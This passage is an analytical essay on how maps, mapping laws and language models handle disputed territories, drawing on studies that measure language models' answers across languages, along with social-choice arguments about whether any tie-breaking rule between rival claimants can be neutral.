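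The board said that the earlier arrangement was much more acceptable to the community as a whole, and that it did not want to weaken the general rule. Martin Koppenhoefer, a mapper who asked a later board to reconsider, thought the decision had weakened it. He argued that the rule exists to settle cases like Crimea, so any exception makes the map less neutral. Samu (2020), in *Crimea situation*, replied that mappers should add empathy to the rule, because following its "cold logic" would also mean publishing the nesting places of vulnerable species.

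Koppenhoefer was right about consistency. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Disputed territories* still lists Crimea in both Russia and Ukraine, and reports that, as of 2023, mappers kept Abkhazia and South Ossetia inside Georgia, although Georgia does not control them. But applying the rule consistently would not have been neutral either. The rule doesn't decide who is entitled to a place, but it favors whoever holds it, because a successful invasion eventually moves the line. It also works badly during an invasion, when both armies are on the ground. In 2022 Ukrainian mappers asked everyone to stop mapping Ukraine while the fighting went on.

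Governments mostly tolerate the rule, but *Board/Minutes/2026-05* (Kazazi, 2026) records complaints to the board about boundaries in Cyprus, Georgia and Kuwait. Cyprus's ambassador in London described being on the island when Turkey invaded. According to the minutes, his letter was heartfelt but does not change the policy, under which borders show "which police and army are in charge". Objections over Crimea did change the policy, so he might fairly ask why his did not. The board is now rewriting the 2013 document.

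The foundation's best answer to all of them is that its data is free to reuse, so anyone who dislikes a border can publish a map with a different one. An Indian version of OpenStreetMap already draws India's borders as India claims them.

### A different border for each audience

Commercial mapmakers often make these alternative versions themselves. Google has long shown users in India all of Kashmir inside India, while users elsewhere see dashed lines. In 2019 Apple showed Crimea as Russian to people using its maps in Russia, and Ukraine protested. Mapmakers do the same with names. After Donald Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America" in 2025, Google and Apple adopted the new name for users in the United States, as Boston 25 News' *This truth emerges as political situations change fast* reports, but MapQuest did not.

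A demonstration for Kashmir on OpenStreetMap's website shows how software can do this from one database. Each piece of border carries tags for the countries that claim it and the countries that dispute it. The software then draws the map for a chosen country:

1. It draws a line in red if that country claims it as a border.
2. It leaves out a line that the country disputes.
3. It draws the remaining lines in green, as the situation on the ground.

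A missing tag produces a false border. Mappers had tagged most of the line of control between India and Pakistan as disputed by both countries, but they had missed some segments, so those still appeared in green.

Offering a choice of views can itself offend people. Natural Earth, a free dataset for mapmakers, draws borders according to who controls the territory because "laws vary country to country", as its *Disputed boundaries policy* explains. Since 2021 it has also offered alternative sets of borders. In *The problem of county borders in Natural Earth dataset* (2024), the Ukrainian critic zverok complains that the set with Crimea in Ukraine is labelled "Ukraine's point of view" rather than "internationally recognized borders". This is a good objection, because offering every country its own version makes a border that most of the world accepts look like one opinion among several.

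Showing each audience its own border leaves open which version is right, and it requires the company to know which audience a person belongs to. That is easy in Delhi or Beijing, but the company can't choose a map for the homeowner until it has decided which country her town is in.

Showing each country its own version of a map gives companies access to both markets, and it benefits governments because their citizens rarely see a rival's map. Nobody negotiated this arrangement. Each government accepts the version its own citizens see, though it may still protest about the others.

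### When the law dictates the border

Some states do not let mapmakers stay neutral on disputed borders. In India, publishing a map of the country that does not match those of the Survey of India, the government's mapping agency, is punishable by up to six months in prison under a 1961 criminal statute, as amended. China's 2015 map regulations require mapmakers to follow the official standard for national borders, and most must get approval before publishing. In the United States, by contrast, the Department of State's guidance on disputed borders applies only to the federal government's own mapmakers.

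India and China both claim two large areas in the Himalayas. China controls Aksai Chin, which India considers part of Ladakh. India governs Arunachal Pradesh, which China calls South Tibet. Each country's official maps show both areas as its own territory, so a single map can't satisfy both countries' laws.

| Borders on the map | Under Indian law | Under Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| India's official borders | Allowed | Forbidden |
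| China's official borders | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Borders according to control | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Both areas marked as disputed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The two maps that avoid taking a side are the only ones that break both laws. An OpenStreetMap volunteer made the same point about Kashmir in the mailing-list thread *OSMF silently sides with Russia?*. The volunteer caricatured the choice as one between a map that was illegal in Pakistan, illegal in India, or illegal in both, and said that the last "seemed preferable".

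The UN faced this problem in September 2026, when the General Assembly endorsed a world map that shows the sizes of the continents more accurately. *Outrage in Arunachal Over UN Geospatial Map* (Das, 2026) reports that a recent UN map showed Arunachal Pradesh and Aksai Chin outside India, as separate regions between India and China. Separating the areas from both countries did not make the map look neutral to people in Arunachal Pradesh. Politicians there objected, and a retired police chief said that India should file a protest.

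Publishing a different map in each country can satisfy both laws, but only if each state regulates just the maps used on its own territory. China also regulates maps printed there for export. In 2019 customs officers in Qingdao destroyed almost 29,000 English-language export maps that showed Taiwan as a separate country and drew the border with India incorrectly by China's standard. An Indian publisher therefore can't use a Chinese printer for a school atlas that complies with Indian law.

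## What language models say about disputed territory

When someone asks a chatbot who owns a disputed island, the answer may depend on which claimant's language the question is in. Some mapmakers deliberately show each country the border it expects, and language models can do something similar without anyone having planned it.

### BorderLines

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, ran the first large test of how language models answer questions about disputed territory. They took 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, such as whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco. They machine-translated the questions into the claimants' languages and kept an English version of each, which made 726 questions in 49 languages. They named this dataset BorderLines and used it to test GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest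 model, and several earlier models.

A single country controlled 161 of the territories, and the researchers used that country as the reference answer. They measured bias as

bias = (C − N) / N

C is how often the model names the controlling country when asked in that country's language, and N is how often it does so when asked in another claimant's language. Suppose a model answers questions about ten territories, each with two claimants. It names the controller eight times in the controllers' languages and five times in their rivals' languages. C is then 80%, N is 50%, and the bias is (80 − 50)/50, or 60%. A model whose answers never depend on the language has no bias on this measure, even if it often names a country that is not in control. Because the gap between C and N is divided by N, the same gap produces a larger bias when N is low. If C were 50% and N 20%, the bias would be 150%.

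The researchers gave GPT-4 the questions with different instructions, all of which required it to pick one claimant:

| Instruction to GPT-4 | C | N | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most likely claimant | 76.9% | 63.2% | 21.6% |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10.2% |
| Answer as a citizen of the country whose language the question is in | 80.6% | 60.3% | 33.8% |

The peacekeeper instruction halved the average bias, but it made some answers less consistent across languages. Under the plain instruction, GPT-4 assigned Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. As a peacekeeper, it answered "Ukraine" in both. But for the Golan Heights, GPT-4 answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic under the plain instruction, and the peacekeeper instruction changed the Arabic answer to "Syria". Its answers about Taiwan also split between the two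 forms of written Chinese. For the 90 territories without a single controller, the peacekeeper's answers agreed across languages less often than those given under the plain instruction.

The language of a prompt could change a model's reasons as well as its answer. The researchers told GPT-4 to consider religion and language when deciding who owned the Golan Heights. In Hebrew, it assigned the territory to Israel, citing Judaism and the Hebrew language. In Arabic, it chose Syria, citing Islam and the Arabic language. Neither argument was good, because the population is about half Israeli and half Arab, and most of the Arabs are Druze.

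Li and colleagues treated the country that controls a territory, rather than the one with legal title, as the correct answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 test of how many facts a model knows, took its answers from Wikidata, a public database. The test lists a cape in Crimea under Ukraine, and a cay in the Spratly Islands under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim the cay. A model that always assigned Crimea to Russia would do well under Li and colleagues' rule but badly under the Wikidata answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports that a check of its answers found this problem, and it suggests dropping the question about the cay.

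### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Newer models still answer differently in different languages. For *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine. The statements formed ten pairs, each with one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian statement. In one pair, the first statement was that Russia's historical ties to Crimea provide a legitimate basis for its claim, and the second was that Ukraine's internationally recognised borders provide a legitimate basis for Ukraine's. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for 67,200 scores in total.

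Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The balance leaned towards Ukraine in every language, though much less in Russian than in Ukrainian. It was −70.49 in Ukrainian, −53.87 in Swedish, −44.97 in Russian, −42.72 in Mandarin and −27.31 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

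He then gave each country the average score of its official languages. Countries with more Russia-leaning scores tended to have more favourable public views of Russia (a correlation of 0.569 across 35 countries), support Ukraine less in six UN votes (0.384 across 183), and give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.707 across 41 donors). Many countries share English, French or Spanish, so their scores are not independent. When Chupilkin left out countries that use those languages, the correlations stayed in the same direction.

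He suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the text used to train models. But he did not trace any training data, and ordinary journalism in each language could produce the same correlations. He chose the statements himself, did not register his plan in advance, and relied on automatic checks of the translations. The Sango score is particularly hard to interpret, because a model that is weak in a language may give less decisive ratings, which would move the balance towards zero. Weak language ability is a much less plausible explanation for Russian or Mandarin.

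Three of the ten pairs concern who should hold territory. The others cover matters such as sanctions and NATO, so the overall balance is only partly about borders. Leaving out any single pair hardly changed the ranking of countries.

### Islands, Kashmir and Taiwan

Similar effects have been found in other disputes. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) questioned nine models about 24 political issues, including Crimea, Kashmir, the Kuril Islands and the Aegean islands. In seven of these issues, the two sides speak different languages. In 36.7% of those cases, a model's answers supported one side in one language and the other side in the other. GPT-4o-mini's answers, for instance, supported Greece's position in the Aegean when the question was in Greek, and Türkiye's when it was in Turkish.

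The models mostly took sides in English too. All nine backed Greece, eight backed Ukraine over Crimea, and eight backed India over Kashmir. The exception on Kashmir, o3-mini, was neutral at first but took a side each time the researchers asked in a different way. A developer could make a model consistent by having it translate every question into English first, but the model would then give everyone the answer it gives English speakers.

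The developer's country can also matter. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tested a Korean, a Chinese, a Japanese and an American model, together with GPT-4, on four East Asian disputes. The Korean model mostly assigned Dokdo, islets that Japan also claims and calls Takeshima, to Korea even when the question was in Japanese. But neither the Chinese nor the Japanese model consistently supported its own country's claim to the Senkaku Islands, which China calls Diaoyu. Four of the five models were small and each language had only 16 questions, so this is weak evidence about current systems. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, analysed a much larger sample of 19,712 responses about tensions between the United States and China. They found that developer, language and subject mattered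 about equally, and that all eleven models leaned more towards China in Mandarin.

Taiwan complicates the pattern. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions to 17 models in Chinese and in English. Several American models did worse in Chinese, as one would expect if they had learned from mainland Chinese text. But DeepSeek Chat, a Chinese model, passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English, the only statistically significant gap in the study. Ko suspects that its developer tuned the English answers for foreign readers, but calls this speculative. The paper counts 15 models whose answers depended on the language, but in its own results three of these passed and failed the same questions in both languages.

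Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature, and an answer could pass only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. The scores therefore measure how closely a model's answers match one claimant's position, and a neutral model could fail.

A later experiment isolates the effect of language better because it changes only the script, so bad translation cannot explain the result. Taiwan uses Traditional Chinese characters and mainland China uses Simplified ones, and software can convert one into the other without changing the words. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) asked a model from the American company Nvidia whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The probability of a "yes" was 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones.

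### A tie-breaking rule nobody chose

In many of these tests, the answer changes with the language of the question, although nobody chose language as a tie-breaking rule. This is probably because people who write in different languages describe the same dispute differently, and models learn from all of their accounts. For example, in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of articles from state media, Russian outlets report that 96–97% of Crimean voters supported "reunification" and give the region's leader his official title, while Ukrainian outlets call him the head of a "puppet government". Such differences could plausibly explain why the models' answers vary, but nobody has shown that these articles caused any particular answer.

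A proposal to assign territory by the user's language would have been easy to reject, because most people in Crimea speak Russian, including some who want to return to Ukraine. If the homeowner is bilingual, she could read that her town belongs to North when she asks in one language and to South when she asks in the other, with no reason to suspect that the language mattered. A company that draws a different border for each country at least does so knowingly, and someone there can answer a complaint.

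Even when the language stays the same, the claimants' names affect a model's analysis. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) invented war-crimes cases and similar legal scenarios, then swapped the attacking and attacked countries while keeping every other fact the same. Another model scored the difference between the two analyses from 0 to 15. For all seven models tested, the analyses differed more for countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than for fictional or uncontested pairs, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. Sometimes a model analysed the scenario with one country as the attacker but refused, or called the facts wrong, when the roles were reversed.

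### Listing every claim

A model could avoid choosing a side by listing every claim, and many models already do this when they can. Kim and Kim got mostly neutral or non-committal answers to open questions, but the answers favored one side more clearly when the models had to choose.

Some tests don't allow this kind of answer. The instructions in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), which also tests models on who owns disputed territories, forbid the answers "All" and "None". Scoring can also penalise a list of claims. Ko found that keyword rules, including those from the earlier Taiwan test, failed the models closest to Taiwan's position mostly because they attributed Beijing's claim to Beijing or denied it. Training a model to do well on such tests could teach it to stop mentioning the other side's claim.

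The best evidence on what listing rival claims achieves comes from disputed inventions. For *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages who had made 21 contested inventions and discoveries. Only 4.6% of the 75,896 answers named one person and left out every rival, so the models mostly acknowledged the dispute. But the language affected which claimants they named. Alexander Popov, whom Russia honours as the inventor of radio, appeared in 85% of answers in Russian and 48% in other languages. Alberto Santos-Dumont, Brazil's aviation pioneer, appeared in 81% of answers in Portuguese and 66% in other languages. The Wright brothers appeared in at least 98% of answers whatever the language.

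Listing claimants still involves choosing whom to include, and those left out are usually the ones with less power. Answers about the discovery of insulin named only one claimant 23.6% of the time, usually Frederick Banting rather than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. The effect might be smaller for territory, where both claimants are often states with large archives and news agencies, but it could be larger when a claimant is an indigenous nation whose language has little text online.

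Answers also left out every rival less often when the question named two candidates (3.1%) than when it named nobody (11.2%). Asking whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine should therefore help to keep both in the answer, but that question leaves out the Crimean Tatars, whom Ukraine recognises as an indigenous people of the peninsula. BorderLines similarly counts only countries on the ISO list as claimants, so neither Kosovo nor the Wet'suwet'en could be one.

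An answer can name every claimant and still favour one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) includes a sample answer about Taiwan that gives Beijing's claim and then notes that Taiwan has its own constitution, government and military. The answer also says that the UN recognises Beijing's claim, citing a 1971 General Assembly resolution, but that resolution decided who represents China at the UN and does not mention Taiwan. It adds that no country officially recognises Taiwan as a sovereign state, although a few countries still have diplomatic relations with Taipei. Because the answer is laid out like a neutral summary, a reader could mistake it for one.

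A list of claimants is still better than a single name, since it at least shows the reader that a dispute exists. But someone has to decide who counts as a claimant, and whether a claim that nearly every state rejects should get as much space as one that nearly every state accepts. If a model has no stable way to settle those questions, its answers will probably differ between languages, regardless of its developer's published rules on balance.

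### From answers to actions

These studies test models' answers about a territory, not agents' actions there. Chupilkin sent one message per test and gave the models no tools. Li and colleagues asked for one choice from a short list, which is closer to filling in a form, but no action followed the choice.

An agent registering the homeowner's house has to file the form with either North or South. It might explain the dispute to her fairly and then file with North because North's website came up first or because the country menu did not offer South, so a balanced explanation is poor evidence of what the agent will do next. It might also tell her that the town belongs to South and still file with North because she asked it to.

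It is also unclear which language would matter. The homeowner might write in South's language, the developer's instructions might be in English, and North's form would be in North's language. In the audit of inventions, the models replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's. A direct test would give agents the same request in each claimant's language, along with working copies of both land registers, and record where they filed.

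## Whether a tie-breaking rule can be neutral

A developer could give the agent a tie-breaking rule that determines which claimant to follow when their demands conflict, so that the language of a request doesn't decide where the homeowner's form goes. North and South would both ask whether the rule is neutral between them, but a rule can be neutral in some senses and not in others.

### Reasons, treatment and effects

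Political philosophers have mostly discussed neutrality as something a state owes to its citizens' different ideas of a good life, such as their religions. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, describes a state that adopts a policy with certain intentions and expects it to have certain effects. Neutrality can concern the intentions, the policy or the effects:

- **Neutral reasons.** The state does not act because it thinks one way of life is better than another, or in order to make one succeed.
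- **Equal treatment.** The state gives each way of life the same amount of help or hindrance.
- **Neutral effects.** No way of life gains more from the policy than another, compared with some baseline.

John Rawls called neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible" (quoted in *Embracing Contradiction*, 2025), because a society's basic institutions are bound to favour some ways of life. Will Kymlicka argued that liberals should want neutral reasons instead, since some ways of life will lose followers wherever people are free to choose. Patten thinks neutral reasons are too easy to supply. Suppose legislators take no view on whether the majority church's teachings are true, but establish it because they expect citizens to obey a religious state more readily. Their reason is neutral between religions, but members of other churches would hardly call the policy neutral.

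An arms embargo can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. In September 1991 the Security Council banned weapons deliveries to all of Yugoslavia to reduce the fighting, and it kept the ban after Bosnia became independent. The Council's reason was neutral, but the ban hurt the Bosnian government more, because the government had very little heavy weaponry and the Bosnian Serb forces had taken over much of the Yugoslav army's. Whether the Council treated the two sides equally depends on whether equal treatment means imposing the same ban on both or affecting both to the same degree.

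A rule for choosing between claimants can have neutral reasons. "Follow whoever patrols the town" might rest only on the fact that somebody has to run the waterworks. But South could make Patten's complaint, that North wins every time, however innocent the reason. When an agent can follow only one claimant, the effects can't be neutral. The agent can treat the two equally if it has something to divide or many similar decisions to split between them, but with a single form it can give them at most an equal chance.

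### Why a symmetrical rule cannot choose

Economists who study how to combine several people's preferences into one decision use stricter conditions. Suppose North keeps a red land register and South keeps a blue one, and each demands that the agent use its own. A perfectly even-handed rule would seem to need these properties:

- It ignores the claimants' names. If North and South exchanged demands, the answer would stay the same. Economists call this anonymity.
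- It ignores the options' names. If every demand for red became a demand for blue and the reverse, the answer would switch colour too. Economists call this neutrality, in a narrower sense than the philosophers'.
- It always picks exactly one register.

No rule has all of these properties. The proof, which Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, gives in a few lines, runs as follows:

1. North demands red and South demands blue. Suppose the rule picks red.
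2. Swap the registers' names, so that North demands blue and South demands red. The rule ignores the options' names, so it must now pick blue.
3. Swap the claimants' names too, so that North demands red and South demands blue. The rule ignores the claimants' names, so it must still pick blue.
4. This is the same case as in step 1, where the rule picked red.

Starting with blue leads to the same contradiction. A rule that always chooses must therefore favour a claimant or a register simply because of which one it is.

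In 1983, the economist Hervé Moulin found the general condition for an even-handed rule to exist when every claimant ranks all the options. According to Bubboloni and Gori's *Anonymous and neutral majority rules* (2015), such a rule exists if and only if the number of options cannot be written as a sum of divisors, each greater than 1, of the number of claimants. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) gives a different proof of the same condition. With two claimants, the only such divisor is 2, so no even-handed rule exists for two options, four (2 + 2), or any other even number.

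| Claimants | Divisors above 1 | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |
| 3 | 3 | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| 4 | 2, 4 | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |
| 5 | 5 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 6 | 2, 3, 6 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Divisors matter because a perfect tie requires claimants to divide into equal groups. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) gives the classic example, with three voters and three options. One voter ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A produces the same set of rankings, so the rankings give no basis for choosing a winner.

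The table shows that two claimants can have an even-handed rule if there are three options, but that rule may have to pick the option both like least. Suppose the agent can also file nowhere. North ranks red first, blue second and nowhere last, and South ranks blue first, red second and nowhere last. Swapping both the claimants and the registers leaves these rankings unchanged, so the rule can't pick either colour and has to pick "nowhere". Moulin also considered even-handed rules that never pick an option when everybody prefers another one. These exist only if every prime number that divides the number of claimants is larger than the number of options, a condition that two claimants can never meet.

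A majority can settle a dispute among three claimants over two registers, but counting claimants this way gives North a reason to create another one, for instance by helping the town declare itself an independent republic that prefers the red register.

### Tossing a coin

Feys proves more generally that if even one perfectly symmetrical case can arise, a rule that ignores names must either leave the tie unbroken or bring in something from outside, such as a coin toss. A coin toss gives each claimant the same chance, and people accept lotteries for serious matters. In January 2018, Virginia officials drew a name from a bowl to fill a tied seat in the state legislature. The draw gave the Republicans control of the chamber, and the losing candidate conceded within a week.

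In Virginia, both candidates had earned their chance by winning the same number of votes, but claimants to a territory may have done nothing comparable. If an army marched into a town and claimed it, a random draw would give the army an even chance of being followed, even if its claim had no basis.

An agent would also have to decide how often to toss a coin. If it tossed for every form, half the houses in the homeowner's street would end up in each register, and anyone who disliked the result could submit the form again. Tossing once for the whole town avoids this, but then a single toss would determine which government's law everyone there lives under.

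### Dividing what is in dispute

Judges sometimes divide what is in dispute instead, as the International Court of Justice did with the pool at Soum. The Talmud has a rule for two people holding a garment when one claims all of it and the other claims half. The first gets three-quarters and the second gets one-quarter. *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) explains that the second person, by claiming only half, concedes the other half to the first. They then split the disputed half equally.

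For a total E and claims d₁ and d₂, the award to claimant 1 is

x₁ = (E − d₂)₊ + ½ [E − (E − d₁)₊ − (E − d₂)₊]

where (z)₊ means z, or zero if z is negative. The first part is what claimant 2 concedes, and the second is half of what remains in dispute. Suppose North claims all 100 square kilometres of a district and South claims 50. South concedes 50 and North concedes nothing, so 50 are in dispute. North receives 50 + 25 = 75 and South receives 25.

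South received less because it claimed less. If it had claimed 80 square kilometres, it would have conceded 20, left 80 in dispute and received 40. If it had claimed everything, it would have received 50. Each extra square kilometre that South claims brings it half a square kilometre, whether or not it has any right to the land.

In *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne (2026) point out that every standard rule for dividing an estate gives people a reason to exaggerate. They cite an earlier finding that a wide class of rules leads to equal shares if claiming is free and everyone faces the same upper limit. They propose making false claims expensive. With two claimants, the garment rule makes truthfulness the best policy if supporting a true claim costs at most half of the amount claimed and supporting a false one costs at least half. They prove that no other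 reasonably smooth rule works over as wide a range of costs. Under the proportional rule, which most courts use for bankruptcies, truthfulness is no longer the best policy if supporting a true claim costs anything at all.

This could work for creditors, because a court can examine their invoices and punish fraud. It is much harder for North and South, because only a body that both accept could penalize false claims, and they could ask such a body to decide who owned the district.

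Aumann and Maschler also note that in a bankruptcy all the debts are real and there is too little money, but the two claims to the garment cannot both be right. A territorial dispute looks more like the garment. If South has good title to the whole district, an even split takes half of it away. Some things also can't be divided. The agent can't put half of the homeowner's house in each register, because each government would use its half as grounds for prosecution or confiscation.

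### The differences between real claimants

North and South can answer that the proof barely applies to them, because real claimants are never interchangeable. North has police in the town, South has treaties, and the two differ in their history there and their popular support. A rule can use such differences without naming either claimant. For example, "follow whoever has effective control" gives an answer whenever control is clear.

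This is a good answer to the proof as mathematics. But the parties disagree about which difference should count, and each choice has a predictable winner. Control favours North and title favours South. History favours whichever of them held the town on the chosen start date. The result of a test based on popular support depends on who is polled.

Suppose the agent's developer tries to avoid choosing a criterion by asking the claimants to choose one. North proposes control and South proposes title. The proof applies again, with "control" and "title" in place of red and blue, so no even-handed rule can pick one.

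Criteria do differ from colours, because people can give reasons for them. A developer could put a clear title ahead of control, as international judges do, to avoid rewarding conquest. That is a good reason, but North rejects it, and some residents may too.

### Who gets to vote

Letting the residents decide is not a workable alternative to choosing between control and title if it relies on democratic theory alone. The political scientist Frederick Whelan explained why in 1983. A vote requires a list of voters. If people dispute the list, they could vote on it, but that vote would also need a list, and so on without end. Eventually somebody has to decide who belongs without holding a vote. Whelan called this the boundary problem, referring to the boundary of a self-governing community.

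Suppose 6,000 of the town's 10,000 residents prefer North and 4,000 prefer South. Another 5,000 people fled when North's army arrived, and all of them prefer South. North wins a vote of the current residents by 6,000 to 4,000. If the refugees vote too, South wins by 9,000 to 6,000.

The choice of area matters as much as the choice of people. In 1918 a party that wanted an independent Ireland won most of the island's seats in the British parliament. Most people in the six counties that became Northern Ireland wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, but most people in two of those counties, Fermanagh and Tyrone, did not. Majority rule could therefore justify three different borders, depending on whether it was applied to the whole island, the six counties together or each county separately.

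One proposal is to give a vote to everyone the decision affects. The philosopher Robert Goodin showed in 2007 that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. He thought the only consistent version includes everyone any possible decision might affect, which usually means nearly everybody. In the town's case, it would give a vote to all the citizens of both countries, and the more populous country would probably win.

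The UN planned a referendum in Western Sahara for 1992 but never held it, largely because Morocco and Polisario could not agree on who should vote. By early 2000, officials had accepted about 86,000 of almost 200,000 applicants as voters, and more than 130,000 appeals followed.

### Doing nothing

An agent that finds no acceptable rule could decline to act for either side. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is not neutral either, because taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. The paper gives the example of international conflicts, where a neutral stance often benefits the stronger nation.

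While the agent does nothing, North's police keep patrolling the town and its land office keeps issuing deeds. People who move in from elsewhere in North build houses and have children there. The agent's refusal therefore favors North, because South needs the situation to change. Delay can also improve the holder's legal position, as it did in northern Cyprus.

But abstaining favours whichever side can manage without the outsider, and that is not always the stronger side. North can patrol the town without anyone's help, but it may be unable to sell houses there unless foreign banks and software accept its deeds. If they all refuse, North loses more than South, which is roughly what the duty of non-recognition is meant to achieve. One agent's refusal to file one form doesn't affect North in this way, but the homeowner may lose her house because of it.

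### Neutrality for limited purposes

None of this rules out a more modest kind of neutrality. Patten points out that a party can be neutral between two others for reasons that aren't themselves neutral. In his example, the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to stay friends with Sweden. Its motive is selfish, but Denmark and Norway can still rely on its neutrality. Likewise, a tie-breaking rule only has to be neutral between North and South on the matters it covers, and its foundations don't have to be acceptable to everyone.

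Patten also thinks neutrality has limits. He bases neutrality on the idea that everyone should have a fair opportunity to direct their own life, so the state does not owe it to a way of life that denies others this opportunity. His argument concerns citizens, but a similar limit seems plausible for claimants. A government that seized the town by ignoring its neighbour's border has a weak case for demanding that outsiders treat both governments alike.

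A rule can be modestly neutral if it is fixed before anybody knows whom it will help. African governments did something like this in 1964 when they pledged to respect the borders they had at independence. Most could not tell whether the pledge would help or hurt them in a later dispute. Somalia and Morocco could, because they already claimed land from their neighbours, and they objected. A developer who writes a rule today is in much the same position as Somalia and Morocco, since anyone can look up which side "follow control" would favour in Crimea. The case for the rule's neutrality is stronger for disputes that have not started yet.

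A rule fixed in advance also has to be precise. Sudan's 2005 peace agreement promised two referendums in January 2011. Southern Sudanese voted for independence on schedule, but the vote in Abyei, a district on the new border, did not take place. The agreement gave the vote there to the Ngok Dinka people and to other Sudanese "residing in the area", and the two sides could not agree whether this covered the Misseriya, herders who bring their cattle to Abyei for part of each year.

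Claimants can also accept a rule for a narrow purpose, as warring parties do with aid agencies and as Serbia and Kosovo did with a footnote. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 goes further. Argentina, Chile and Britain claim overlapping parts of Antarctica, and nothing anyone does there while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim. This removes the advantage a claimant normally gains by holding territory for a long time. The claimants could agree to this relatively easily because Antarctica has research stations rather than towns. North would give up much more by agreeing that its schools and land office could not support its claim.

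Even where the claimants have agreed on nothing, an outsider can look for reasons that each of them could accept. *A political liberal interpretation of liberal neutrality* (2012), a blog post, counts a law as neutral if the state can justify it to everyone it coerces, even if it affects some people more than others. North and South both say they want the town's children vaccinated, so an agent that orders vaccines through the clinic North runs can give South a reason South already accepts. The homeowner's form is harder to justify to South, which may care about her keeping her house but also has a reason to stop people from using North's register. The agent would have to judge whether South *could* accept a justification that it has in fact rejected.

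### Approximating neutrality in AI

Fisher and colleagues similarly argue that complete political neutrality is impossible for language models, for several reasons besides the problem with inaction. Moderate views are also political, so the middle of the spectrum is not neutral. Being neutral already means valuing tolerance over its alternatives. Nobody can fully check a model's neutrality, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hidden. The people who train a model and the texts it learns from also have biases, and a model that is balanced on average can still lean one way in a particular answer.

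They still think developers should try to come close to neutrality, and they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that it "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight techniques. In a single answer, a model can refuse, say something related but evasive, set out every reasonable view, or label its bias. Across all of a model's answers, its developer can treat every user alike, mirror each user's views, or publish the model's known biases. Across the market, people can choose among models that lean in different directions.

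Each technique has a drawback. Refusing is safe and clear but useless to the person asking. Setting out every view can give the reader too much to read and make a weak claim look as good as a strong one. When the researchers tested GPT-4o on American political opinions, it set out several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about a fifth of its answers. Another copy of GPT-4o labelled the answers, and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75% of the time.

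Some of the techniques conflict on questions about territory. Treating every user alike would give a Russian and a Ukrainian the same answer about Crimea. Mirroring would give each the answer they prefer, as mapmakers do when they draw a different border for each country. This would hide the dispute from both. Fisher and colleagues mark mirroring down on fairness but credit it with respecting users' choices.

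The techniques also work better for answers than for actions, because an agent can't put both governments' claims into one form. The agent can still refuse, treat all applicants alike, or tell them which register it uses and why.

Approximating neutrality can make sense even if, as Fisher and colleagues argue, no neutral point exists, because people can often tell which of two rules is more partial without knowing what a perfectly neutral one would be. For example, an agent that warns the homeowner what each government may do to her, and then uses the register she names, is less partial than one that files with North without telling her about South.

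## Rules an AI agent could follow when authorities conflict

An agent can let the homeowner choose a register for her own house, but it needs another rule when a request affects someone else's property. Researchers have proposed ways to work out whose law applies, and AI developers have published rules on law and politics for their models. Few of them seem to have had disputed territory in mind.

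### Connections to a legal system

Kolt and colleagues want developers to determine the relevant jurisdiction using established choice-of-law principles. The answer could depend on factors such as the location of the system's operations, its servers, its developer, its user, its deployer (a business that uses a developer's model to serve customers) or the people its actions affect. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among these factors.

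Suppose a couple in Hove ask an agent to buy a house in Lapithos, northern Cyprus, from a seller whose deed was issued in the north. The land's Greek Cypriot owner fled in 1974. The agent's developer is in California, its servers are in Ireland, and its deployer is a property service in London. California, Ireland and England all refer questions about land ownership to the law of the place where the land lies, so applying any of their laws still leaves the agent with the dispute over Lapithos. The location of the people affected doesn't settle the question either, because the seller lives under one authority and the displaced owner under the other.

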